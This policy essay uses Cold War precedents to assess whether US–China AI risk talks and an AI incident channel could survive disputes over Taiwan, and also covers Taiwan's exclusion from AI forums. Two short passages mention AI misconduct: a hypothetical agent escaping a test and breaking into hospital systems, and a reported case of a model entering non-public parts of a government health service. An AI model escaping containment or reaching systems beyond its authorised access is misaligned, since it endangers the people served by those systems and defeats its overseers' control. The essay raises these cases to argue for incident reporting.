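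Talks on limiting the missiles themselves took longer to arrange. Lyndon Johnson pressed for them from early 1967, but Soviet leaders put him off by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to a State Department summary of the period's documents. American diplomats in Moscow had described a "controlled" freeze in relations over Vietnam, with exceptions for agreements the Soviets badly wanted, such as a treaty on outer space. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin agreed to arms talks in June 1968, even though the war was still going on. Johnson had cut back the bombing of North Vietnam in March, which may have helped.

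That freeze is probably the closest Cold War parallel to Beijing's habits. Moscow objected to American military action against a friendly country, refused to discuss some subjects but not others, and relented after about 17 months without getting the settlement it had asked for.

On 20 August 1968 Kosygin proposed that delegations start work in Geneva on 30 September, and supplied a draft announcement (Kosygin 1968). That night Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its Communist government's reforms. The White House called off the summit announcement it had planned for the next day. In his memoir, which CAFE's *A Shattering Moment* quotes, Johnson wrote that he had known anything drastic in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks "at least for a time".

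Johnson still wanted to meet after the August invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks, and in September Moscow was willing. Charles Bohlen, a senior Soviet expert at the State Department, warned that a summit would look like condoning the invasion. Nixon won the November election and let Moscow know that he objected to holding a summit before he took office. Pupyshev concludes in *Lyndon B. Johnson's 1968 Failed Visit to the USSR* that the meeting had every chance of taking place but for the events in Prague and the presidential race.

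The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, nearly 14 months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The delay may have made it harder to limit missiles designed to drop several warheads on separate targets. The United States first flew such missiles four days before the invasion and was deploying them by 1970, and the first SALT agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Nobody can know whether Johnson and Kosygin would have done better, but a fast-moving technology can get ahead of postponed talks, and AI is developing faster than missiles did.

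### Linkage as Nixon and Kissinger meant it

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the talks were still unscheduled, and he decided to demand something in return for them. He explained why in a letter of 4 February to his secretary of state, William Rogers, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*. Johnson's government, he wrote, had tried to keep subjects on which the superpowers agreed separate from their conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but he believed that on the great issues, confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He worried that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while it made trouble elsewhere.

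Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and at a meeting in January he had called arms talks "certainly the carrot". In his letter, he therefore made their timing depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris peace talks on Vietnam, and he kept open the option of holding no talks. But he said he did not want "artificial linkages" between specific points, and he did not list what Moscow had to do. Beijing was similarly vague about what it wanted in exchange for nuclear talks when it refused them in 2024.

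Soviet diplomats disliked linking arms talks to other issues. Yuri Tcherniakov, who was running the embassy in Washington, told a Nixon aide in January that Moscow was highly sensitive to any suggestion of using one subject to "blackmail" it on another. After the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had reported one such American attempt, the Kremlin responded so fiercely that he stopped reporting others. Yet Tcherniakov thought his government would agree to start talks on all the subjects at once. In February Dobrynin similarly said that Soviet leaders were reluctant to accept conditions but would move on several fronts together "on the basis of equality". This let both governments save face, since Washington got its talks on Vietnam and the Middle East and Moscow did not have to admit that they were a condition for arms talks.

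Some American officials doubted that linkage would work. Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran ambassador to Moscow, told Nixon that tying the start of arms talks to political concessions might have the opposite of the intended effect. Another State Department document records that in May, before Nixon had decided how to proceed, Thompson told Dobrynin, on instructions, that Washington hoped to discuss a date soon. By June Washington had offered the talks. *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* (Kissinger, 1969) reports that Dobrynin told Kissinger he was impressed by how deliberately the administration had taken things in order, with the Middle East and Vietnam before SALT. Dobrynin may have been flattering him, and the war in Vietnam went on for years.

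The positions soon reversed. In April 1970 Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, lost popularity at home and began to want a summit as a dramatic peace move. Dobrynin now stalled by raising the Middle East, SALT, South-East Asia and a European security conference. According to the State Department's *U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985), Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets "were playing our game of 1969". Moscow stopped stalling after Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971, and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, invited Nixon within weeks. The side that wanted the meeting more had to make concessions to get it, and the US opening to China made Moscow that side.

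### The summit after the mining of Haiphong

The summit was due to open in Moscow on 22 May 1972. At the end of March, North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet weapons. American bombers attacked the North and accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). Nixon wrote to Kissinger that the summit could not be "the primary consideration" in what he did next. On 8 May he announced that he was mining Haiphong harbour, through which the North received most of its supplies, and resuming the bombing around Haiphong and Hanoi.

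Dobrynin had not expected this. Three days earlier he had reported that Nixon's wish for a productive summit was having "a restraining influence" on the president (Burr, 2007, *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador*). Kissinger expected heavier bombing to make Moscow cancel the summit, and proposed that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. John Connally, the treasury secretary, talked him and Nixon out of it, arguing that whichever side cancelled would be blamed.

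Brezhnev went ahead with the summit, though it is unclear how hard the decision was. The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), written while the summit was under way, infers that a showdown was looming in the leadership around 15 May. Two days later West Germany's parliament approved treaties with the Soviet bloc on which Brezhnev had staked his prestige. He then had the party's Central Committee endorse his policy, and demoted Petro Shelest, his most outspoken critic. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled instead that the leaders were so committed to the summit by then that they never seriously considered cancelling. The CIA's own finding that preparations never stopped fits his account fairly well.

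Both men benefited from reaching agreement. Nixon was running for re-election. Brezhnev wanted to offset Nixon's visit to Beijing that February, and by Shevchenko's account Soviet military leaders hoped that arms limits would save money. They signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim freeze on offensive missiles. They also signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which naval officers from the two countries had negotiated almost entirely by themselves.

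The episode fits poorly with the theory of linkage. Nixon had said that cooperation could not last alongside confrontation elsewhere, but he then escalated a war against a Soviet ally and still counted on Moscow to cooperate. If Trump approved the $14 billion arms package just before a meeting with Xi, he would similarly be counting on Beijing to cooperate, with less reason for confidence.

### Congress sets its own price

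Trade was part of Nixon's bargain with Moscow. Kissinger regarded most economic deals as pure favours to the Soviets and preferred to leave them until last. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Nixon needed Congress's approval to grant those tariffs.

Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added an amendment that denied normal tariffs to Communist countries that restricted emigration. They were chiefly concerned about the Soviet Jews whom Moscow would not let leave. Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, signed it into law in January 1975. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within two weeks, partly because of the amendment and partly because Congress had limited its access to credit. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

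The arms talks continued. In November 1974, while the amendment was before Congress, Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of a second SALT treaty. They met again the next summer and made no substantive progress, but State Department historians attribute the deadlock after Vladivostok to a dispute over Soviet bombers and American cruise missiles.

Jackson–Vanik shows that a president can lose control of linkage to Congress. Nixon and Kissinger had meant to offer trade in exchange for restraint abroad, but Congress attached its own condition to the trade, which a president could not withdraw as easily as one he had set himself. The same could happen with AI. If Congress withheld money for the AI dialogue until Trump sent it the arms package, for example, Beijing would face a demand that Trump could not simply drop.

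The amendment also concerned how Moscow treated people inside its own borders. Soviet leaders had grudgingly bargained over Berlin and the Middle East, but they refused to let an American law dictate their emigration policy. Beijing likewise considers Taiwan an internal affair.

### Afghanistan and the Korean airliner

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II arms treaty in Vienna in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. He still believed that ratifying it would be good for American security but thought the invasion had made considering it "inappropriate at this time", according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980). The Senate never voted on the treaty.

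SALT II was already in trouble before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Edward Rowny, a general who had worked on the negotiations and opposed the result, recalled that it had about 55 votes in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, he says it had been "dead in the water for several months". But a press report from the time, held in the CIA's files, describes White House officials who thought the Senate might still approve it in 1980. The invasion gave Carter a respectable reason to put off a vote he could well have lost. Both governments broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986, so shelving it did less damage than one might expect.

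Ronald Reagan continued arms talks with the Soviet Union after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people aboard were killed. American and Soviet delegations were then negotiating in Geneva on medium-range missiles in Europe (the INF talks) and on long-range weapons (START). Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and other hardliners wanted to stop all contacts. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled that some cited the Nixon–Kissinger version of linkage, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis. Reagan and Shultz decided within two days to stay in both sets of talks.

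On 3 September 1983, two days after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, Reagan told reporters, "I think we've agreed the disarmament talks must continue" (Reagan Library, 1983). Time's *Reagan and Andropov joust over arms control* reported that the INF session opened five days after the attack, and a new START round followed in October. Reagan also had a practical reason to continue, because several NATO governments were about to accept new American missiles and needed to show voters that Washington was trying to negotiate.

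Those missiles ended the talks. Moscow had threatened for weeks to disrupt the negotiations because of the deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF negotiations on 23 November, as the first missiles reached West Germany, and Moscow soon refused to set a date for more START talks. Thomas Simons, an American diplomat, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the Soviets took "a pasting" in world opinion for leaving. They returned to new talks in March 1985, about 16 months later. The Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* attributed their return mainly to Moscow's wish to stop Reagan's planned missile defences.

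The INF talks survived an outrage unrelated to their subject but collapsed over the weapons under negotiation. If AI talks followed the same pattern, new chip rules would endanger them more than supplying missiles to Taiwan would. Beijing's conduct so far suggests the reverse, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the Soviet case.

### What separated the talks that lasted

| Crisis | Talks at stake | What happened | Did both leaders want a result? | Were delegations already at work? |
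|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Hotline and test ban | Agreed within ten months | Yes, after the crisis | On the test ban |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | First SALT talks | Delayed nearly 14 months | Johnson and Kosygin did; Nixon wanted to wait | No |
| Haiphong, 1972 | SALT and the Moscow summit | Went ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | Ratification of SALT II | Shelved for good | Yes, but Carter lacked the votes | Their work was finished |
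| Korean airliner, 1983 | INF and START | Continued | Both wanted to keep talking | Yes |
| American missiles in Europe, 1983 | INF and START | Broke off for about 16 months | Not on terms the other would accept | Yes |

The leaders' need for a result best explains whether talks survived a crisis. It explains why the 1972 summit went ahead, and its absence explains the Soviet walkout in 1983. It does not fully explain 1968, when Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to talk but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped them.

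Whether a crisis touched a vital interest is a less reliable guide to whether talks continued. Moscow kept negotiating after the mining of Haiphong, which embarrassed it but did not threaten Soviet territory, and left talks over the missiles in Europe, which could reach that territory within minutes. This fits the idea that governments leave talks when their own security is at stake. But the Cuban crisis threatened both countries and led to two agreements, and in 1968 Washington postponed talks over Czechoslovakia, which mattered far more to Moscow than to Washington.

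Staff and a schedule helped arms talks survive crises because the talks would continue by default. In September 1983 the negotiators already had a date in Geneva, so they would meet unless Weinberger persuaded Reagan to cancel. In August 1968 there was no delegation and no announced date, so Johnson would have had to launch the talks while Soviet tanks were in Prague. But an established delegation was not enough to save the INF talks in November 1983.

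Six cases are too few to separate these influences properly, but the AI dialogue compares badly with the talks that lasted. Trump has shown little sign of needing it, Beijing calls Taiwan the core of its core interests, and neither government has published a date for the next round or named a standing delegation.

### How far the comparison reaches

Neither superpower claimed Vietnam or Afghanistan as its own. Brezhnev could tolerate the mining of Haiphong because the harbour belonged to an ally. Xi cannot treat weapons for Taiwan as another country's affair without giving up the claim that the island is Chinese. The Baltic states might be a closer comparison. The United States never recognised their annexation by the Soviet Union, and arms talks went on for decades anyway, but Moscow controlled the Baltic states and Washington was not selling them missiles. Arms sales to Taiwan also recur,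 whereas the superpowers could move on from a single crisis. AI talks are therefore probably less safe than the Cold War cases suggest.

AI talks also differ from Cold War arms talks because outsiders cannot count AI models, as Kissinger and Allison acknowledged. In 1972 Kissinger and Brezhnev could bargain over 62 Soviet missile submarines and 41 American ones because satellites let each side check the other's fleet. Underground nuclear tests were harder to check in 1963, and the superpowers banned only the tests they could detect from outside. If AI talks go the same way, they will produce warnings and shared principles well before any limit on models. The hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea are better precedents because neither required anyone to count weapons.

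Kennedy and Khrushchev had also just come close to nuclear war over Cuba when they agreed on the hotline. Washington and Beijing have no such shared experience with AI, since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not bring them close to conflict. A worse accident might persuade them to staff the incident channel quickly, but if it happened during a crisis over Taiwan, they would have to get through that crisis first.

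## Taiwan's absence from AI summits and UN bodies

Washington and Moscow mostly negotiated without other countries, but AI risk talks could move to international forums. In 1992 and 2024, China kept attending large arms control meetings while refusing smaller talks because of arms sales to Taiwan. The $14 billion arms package would give China little reason to leave a forum of some 190 countries that had nothing to do with the sale.

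Hosts of international forums have to decide whether to give Taiwan a seat, a question that never comes up when only two governments meet. Nearly every host of a forum on AI has left Taiwan out.

### Four summits and a testing network

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. Taiwan signed none of the four summits' declarations. Taiwanese officials may have attended side events, since the later summits drew thousands of researchers and company staff.

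| Forum | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not a signatory |
| Paris, 2025 | Attended, refused to sign | Signed | Not a signatory |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Voted against its membership | Supports it | No role |
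| APEC | Member | Member | Member, as "Chinese Taipei" |

None of the four host governments of the AI summits recognises Taiwan, and all of them wanted a Chinese delegation. No host is known to have invited Taiwan, so nobody knows whether China would have stayed away if one had.

Companies can take part in AI summits more easily than governments can. At the Seoul summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed safety commitments even though China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. A Taiwanese chipmaker could presumably do something similar without anyone having to agree on Taiwan's political status.

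Government institutes that test AI models formed a network in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Taiwan has a testing centre but is not a member. China is not a member either, so the members cannot be leaving Taiwan out to keep China in the network. They may want to avoid a Chinese protest, or think Taiwan has little to add because its companies do not build leading models.

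### Resolution 2758 and the UN's AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise each year what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss such findings. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so neither could discuss an incident such as a patrol boat malfunctioning in the Taiwan Strait.

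The United States supports these bodies much less than China does. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Moving AI risk talks to the UN would make China less likely to leave over Taiwan, but the United States might refuse to take part.

Taiwan's government has no place in either body because of Resolution 2758, which the Assembly adopted on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35. The text does not mention Taiwan, but it recognised the People's Republic's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", who then led the Republic of China from Taipei.

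Beijing holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's status anyway. In its view, Taiwan is part of China, so the government that represents China at the UN also represents Taiwan. Chinese officials also point out that the Assembly did not adopt an American proposal to seat both governments. The UN's own lawyers largely share Beijing's position and treat Taiwan as a province of China with no separate status. UN guards turn away visitors who show a Taiwanese passport.

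The United States says the Assembly decided only who holds China's seat and took no position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It also says the resolution does not stop Taiwan from joining the UN's technical work. Taipei adds that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, so the resolution cannot have given Beijing the right to speak for the people there.

The wording of Resolution 2758 favors the American and Taiwanese reading, because the General Assembly could have named Taiwan and didn't. The history is more mixed. The Assembly never voted on the American proposal for two Chinese seats, because Resolution 2758 passed first, but the countries that voted for the resolution knew they were choosing one seat over two. Even if the American and Taiwanese reading prevailed, Taiwan would need a recommendation from the Security Council to join the UN, and China has a veto there.

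Although members of the UN's scientific panel on AI do not speak for governments, the Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. A Taiwanese candidate would therefore need both the Secretary-General and the Assembly to defy Beijing.

In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it as an organisation for governments that any country may join, but China does not count Taiwan as a country. An organisation can admit Taiwan under another label, as the World Trade Organization did in 2002 with "separate customs territory". But China would have much more influence over the rules of an organisation that it founded and hosted.

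### The exception at APEC

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is one of the few international bodies that include Taiwan (Reuters, *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*, 2026). Its 21 members are called "economies", so they don't have to take a position on whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan attends as "Chinese Taipei" under a memorandum from 1991, when both it and China joined. Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting rather than attending.

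China hosted APEC in 2026, and AI was on the agenda all year. In July, Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, attended a meeting of digital and AI ministers in Chengdu, according to her ministry, MODA (2026). The minister, Yennun Huang, had led the delegation himself the year before, when South Korea was host (MODA, 2025). In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers acknowledged the risk of "deliberate misuse of AI" and called on members to exchange information about it. They did not mention loss of human control, military AI or testing advanced models before release.

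The leaders' declaration at Shenzhen in November was similar. APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) encourages members to deal with the malicious use of AI and describes APEC's cooperation as voluntary and non-binding. Beijing had wanted a further statement linking wider use of AI with safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The leaders adopted a further statement, but its title, as given in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), mentions jobs but not AI or safety.

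Taiwan's envoy, Acer founder Stan Shih, told APEC leaders at a meeting chaired by Xi that AI had caused concern about jobs, inequality, misuse and whether people could stay in charge of it (高, *APEC經濟領袖會議落幕 施振榮：引導AI從「智能」邁向「智慧」*, 2026). He also said that AI's future depended on a stable supply of chips. A Taiwanese representative can therefore talk about human control of AI in front of China's leader without China walking out, at least when China is the host and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei".

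Getting Shih there took 17 rounds of negotiations between Taipei and Beijing over two years, largely about equal treatment and the delegates' safety, according to webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). Taipei asked for a written guarantee that it could take part on an equal basis, AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reports. Taiwan's access to other APEC meetings followed no obvious rule. In September Beijing still kept Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, out of a meeting in Guangzhou, citing political reasons. A month later Taiwan's finance minister led a delegation to a meeting in Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *Finance minister leads Taiwan delegation to APEC meeting in Hong Kong* (2026).

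The two sides also quarrelled over the invitation to the leaders' meeting. Taipei wanted a Chinese official to deliver it by hand, as in 2014, and complained that it came by email. Asked about this, Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwan could attend as long as it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). Shih went even though Taipei has never accepted the one-China principle. He shook Xi's hand at the welcome dinner, whereas the previous year's envoy had no contact with Xi, according to Taipei Times (2025).

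Taiwanese scholars thought the visit went smoothly but doubted that it achieved much. "Form was substance, and substance was hollow," Chang Teng-chi of National Taiwan University said, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). APEC's work on AI is also largely hollow, though probably not because of Taiwan's presence. APEC is an economic forum that works by consensus, and the Trump administration would have resisted strong language on AI even if Shih had not attended.

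The APEC arrangement would also be hard to copy. In 1991 Beijing was still trying to recover from the isolation that followed the Tiananmen killings, and it accepted Taiwan's membership as one of the conditions of its own. It has much less need to accept such a condition to join a new AI body.

### What the other forums miss

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Taiwanese data centre and started breaking into hospital computers in Manila and Fujian, engineers in Taiwan would probably know first. Even if the UN ran a system for reporting AI incidents, Taipei would have no recognised office to file a report through. Taipei would most likely call Washington, so Beijing would hear about the accident late, and from a government it doesn't trust on Taiwan.

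Taiwan's knowledge of chips would matter most if governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips existed and who had bought them. TSMC makes most of those chips, and Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble most of the servers that hold them. The US government can already obtain some of this information through its export rules, so other governments could get a count without Taiwan's participation, but China would have good reason to doubt one that came from the US Commerce Department. No such limit is close, so Taiwan's absence is more a future problem than a present one.

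Taiwan's absence is a smaller loss for AI testing. Its digital ministry opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023, which checks language models for qualities such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and security. The centre's staff know how models behave in Taiwanese Mandarin, which foreign testers rarely examine. Some Taiwanese testing would also cause trouble in any forum that included Beijing. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau examined five Chinese AI apps and reported that their answers repeated Beijing's position on the island's status, which a Chinese delegate could not accept as a safety finding.

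Taiwan's parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. The act sets out principles such as human autonomy and accountability, and requires the digital ministry to design a risk classification compatible with international ones, although Taiwanese officials have little say in those international classifications.

Taiwan has unofficial ways to contribute. In 2023 its digital ministry joined the Alignment Assemblies, in which the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asks ordinary people how AI should behave. Taiwanese engineers can join professional standards bodies such as the IEEE as individuals. Taipei also runs workshops for foreign officials with the United States, Japan and other partners. At an APEC trade meeting in Suzhou in May 2026, its delegation offered to share Taiwan's experience in developing AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan willing to share AI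 development with APEC member countries* (2026). These channels let Taiwan share its knowledge in ordinary times, but none gives Taipei a contact in Beijing if there is an accident.

### The World Health Organization's example

Taiwan has also been shut out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly, which it attended as an observer from 2009 to 2016, again as "Chinese Taipei". Its president for nearly all of that time was Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang, with whom Beijing was willing to deal. The invitations stopped after Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party took office. Resolution 2758 had not changed, so Taiwan's access evidently depended on Beijing's opinion of the government in Taipei.

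On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese health officials emailed the WHO about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan and mentioned that doctors were isolating the patients. Taipei later said any specialist would have taken this as a hint that the disease spread between people. The WHO replied that the email did not mention human-to-human transmission. Better access would have let Taiwanese officials press the point in person. This might not have changed much, because the WHO learned of the outbreak from other sources that day. Still, an ambiguous message from an outsider is easy to set aside in the first hours, and those hours matter most in an AI incident.

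### What leaving Taiwan out achieves

A host who really had to choose between China and Taiwan would be right to invite China. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models and Taiwanese companies do not, so a summit on AI accidents without China would leave out many of the developers most likely to cause one.

Excluding Taiwan is unfair to its 23 million people, who will live with rules that their government had no part in writing. It also helps Beijing in the dispute over Taiwan, because Chinese officials can cite each new AI body that leaves Taiwan out as a precedent for excluding it from the next. Taipei clearly worries about precedents, since it insisted after Shenzhen that its treatment there would not set one.

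APEC includes both China and Taiwan, so governments do not always have to choose between them. But Beijing accepts Taiwan there under an old agreement and on humiliating terms, which it can tighten whenever it hosts. In UN bodies, other members have little choice, because China can block Taiwan whatever they prefer. The case for exclusion is weakest in the network of testing institutes. China is not a member, so leaving Taiwan out only spares the others a complaint from Beijing.

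## Designing AI channels that survive a Taiwan crisis

Large forums may keep Chinese officials talking during a dispute over Taiwan, but none of them could pass an urgent warning from Washington to Beijing in the middle of the night. The incident channel could do so if someone answers. Judging by earlier US–China hotlines, getting an answer is probably the hardest part.

### Calls that went unanswered

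The United States and China announced a secure telephone line between their presidents in 1998, and their defence ministries agreed on a separate link in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes what happened when American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts during incidents, through these lines and other means.

| Date | Incident | American attempt | Chinese response |
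|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Clinton called Jiang Zemin, China's leader | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001 | Mid-air collision of a Chinese fighter and a US spy plane | The US ambassador called the Foreign Ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016 | Chinese ship's seizure of a US underwater drone | The Americans radioed the ship | The crew confirmed receipt, then ignored the messages |
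| 2020 | Chinese fear of a US attack before the American election | General Mark Milley used the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Milley and Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| 2023 | US downing of a Chinese balloon | Austin used the defence link | China's defence minister refused the call |

After the balloon incident, the Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Beijing used similar words the next year when it held off on nuclear arms control talks. But Beijing did not formally suspend the defence link in 2022 or 2023, as Elmgren and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. A government can therefore leave calls unanswered without breaking a promise not to close the line.

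Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American patrols near China, much as seatbelts might encourage a speeding driver. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by offering quick reassurance. And no Chinese official wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

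Beijing took the call in 2020, when it feared an attack and wanted to know what the Americans intended. This is only one case, and the list includes no Chinese calls to Washington, but it suggests that Beijing answers when it needs information, as it often would in an AI incident. Warnings about runaway models also don't legitimise American patrols. Better design can help with officials' lack of authority, but it can't make Beijing answer if Xi prefers to keep Washington guessing.

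### What the incident channel still lacks

As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

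Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, offer the fullest published answer. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

This threshold is high. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The event would not meet the definition, but Beijing would certainly have wanted to hear about it if the service had belonged to China's health ministry. The staff of a line reserved for disasters would also get no practice.

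Elmgren and Koh therefore propose three tiers of use, based on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as continuous and running in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. The Australian case could go through routine sharing, which would keep the line in use.

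It is also unclear which incidents the channel covers. Bessent spoke of each government giving notice of serious incidents involving "its" models, but during an attack people may not know whose model is responsible. Elmgren and Koh would leave out clearly hostile incidents that officials have attributed to a state. That is reasonable, but in a crisis officials may blame the other government within hours. The channel would be more useful if it always covered incidents of unknown origin.

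Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only technical facts after an alert, with no accusations and no duty to act. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident and a group to agree on definitions beforehand. The simplest alternative is Christian Ruhl's 2024 suggestion in Lawfare that the two governments agree to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. But a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do most of its damage in that time.

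### Treasury, diplomats or generals

Economic officials have run the new talks so far. Bessent left chip export controls out of the discussion when he proposed the alert system in New York, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the talks also covered sharing information on AI risks.

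This arrangement probably protects the talks better than the foreign or defence ministries would, because Beijing has left trade and finance out of its past protests over Taiwan. If Beijing had boycotted the New York meeting, it would have lost its trade talks. He Lifeng's rank also helps, because a vice-premier can get a decision from Xi much faster than a department head can.

The protection is limited because Beijing could keep discussing tariffs and drop AI from the agenda. Trade disputes are also a risk, and if the trade truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue could collapse with it.

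The larger drawback is a lack of expertise, since the Treasury doesn't test AI models or command ships and He's work is mainly economic. The American experts are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with major US developers to evaluate models before release. China's nearest equivalent is the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the internet regulator, which oversees security assessments of AI models. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing CAISI with the State Department and the CAC with China's Foreign Ministry.

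The proposal to run the incident channel through China's Foreign Ministry carries a risk. China's co-chair in its AI talks with Britain was Sun Xiaobo, who heads the ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI. Sun also led the Chinese side in the nuclear talks that Beijing froze in 2024. If his department ran the incident channel, Beijing might treat it as another arms control forum that it can suspend.

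Defence ministries have information that civilian offices lack, such as whether a drone boat near Taiwan is theirs and whether it is obeying orders. Godek and Elmgren therefore propose handling physical incidents involving military AI through existing defence channels, although these are the channels Beijing has been most willing to shut or ignore.

A mixed arrangement looks best. Bessent and He could remain the political sponsors, while CAISI and the CAC staffed the line and each military posted a liaison officer there. Washington's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is a precedent, with a director from the State Department and usually an Air Force officer as deputy. But a message that several agencies must approve may go out late, and the next treasury secretary may not care about AI. Freeman and McFarland suggest a non-partisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would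 stay on when administrations change.

### A line that keeps running

The technical line should operate whether or not ministers are meeting. Duty officers in both capitals would exchange test messages and minor technical notes every week to build the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Text suits Beijing better than voice, because officials can read a message carefully and consult before they answer. Ruhl also recommends a way to confirm receipt without replying, which would let a junior officer in Beijing acknowledge a message without saying anything that needed approval.

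Communicating by text is well tested, since Washington and Moscow used it on their first hotline, but the equipment is a weaker point. *Call Me Maybe*, a study for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, warns that existing hotlines may fail in the conflicts they are meant to control, including during cyberattacks. A line for AI incidents has to work even when an AI agent has damaged ordinary networks, so it needs its own equipment and a backup route.

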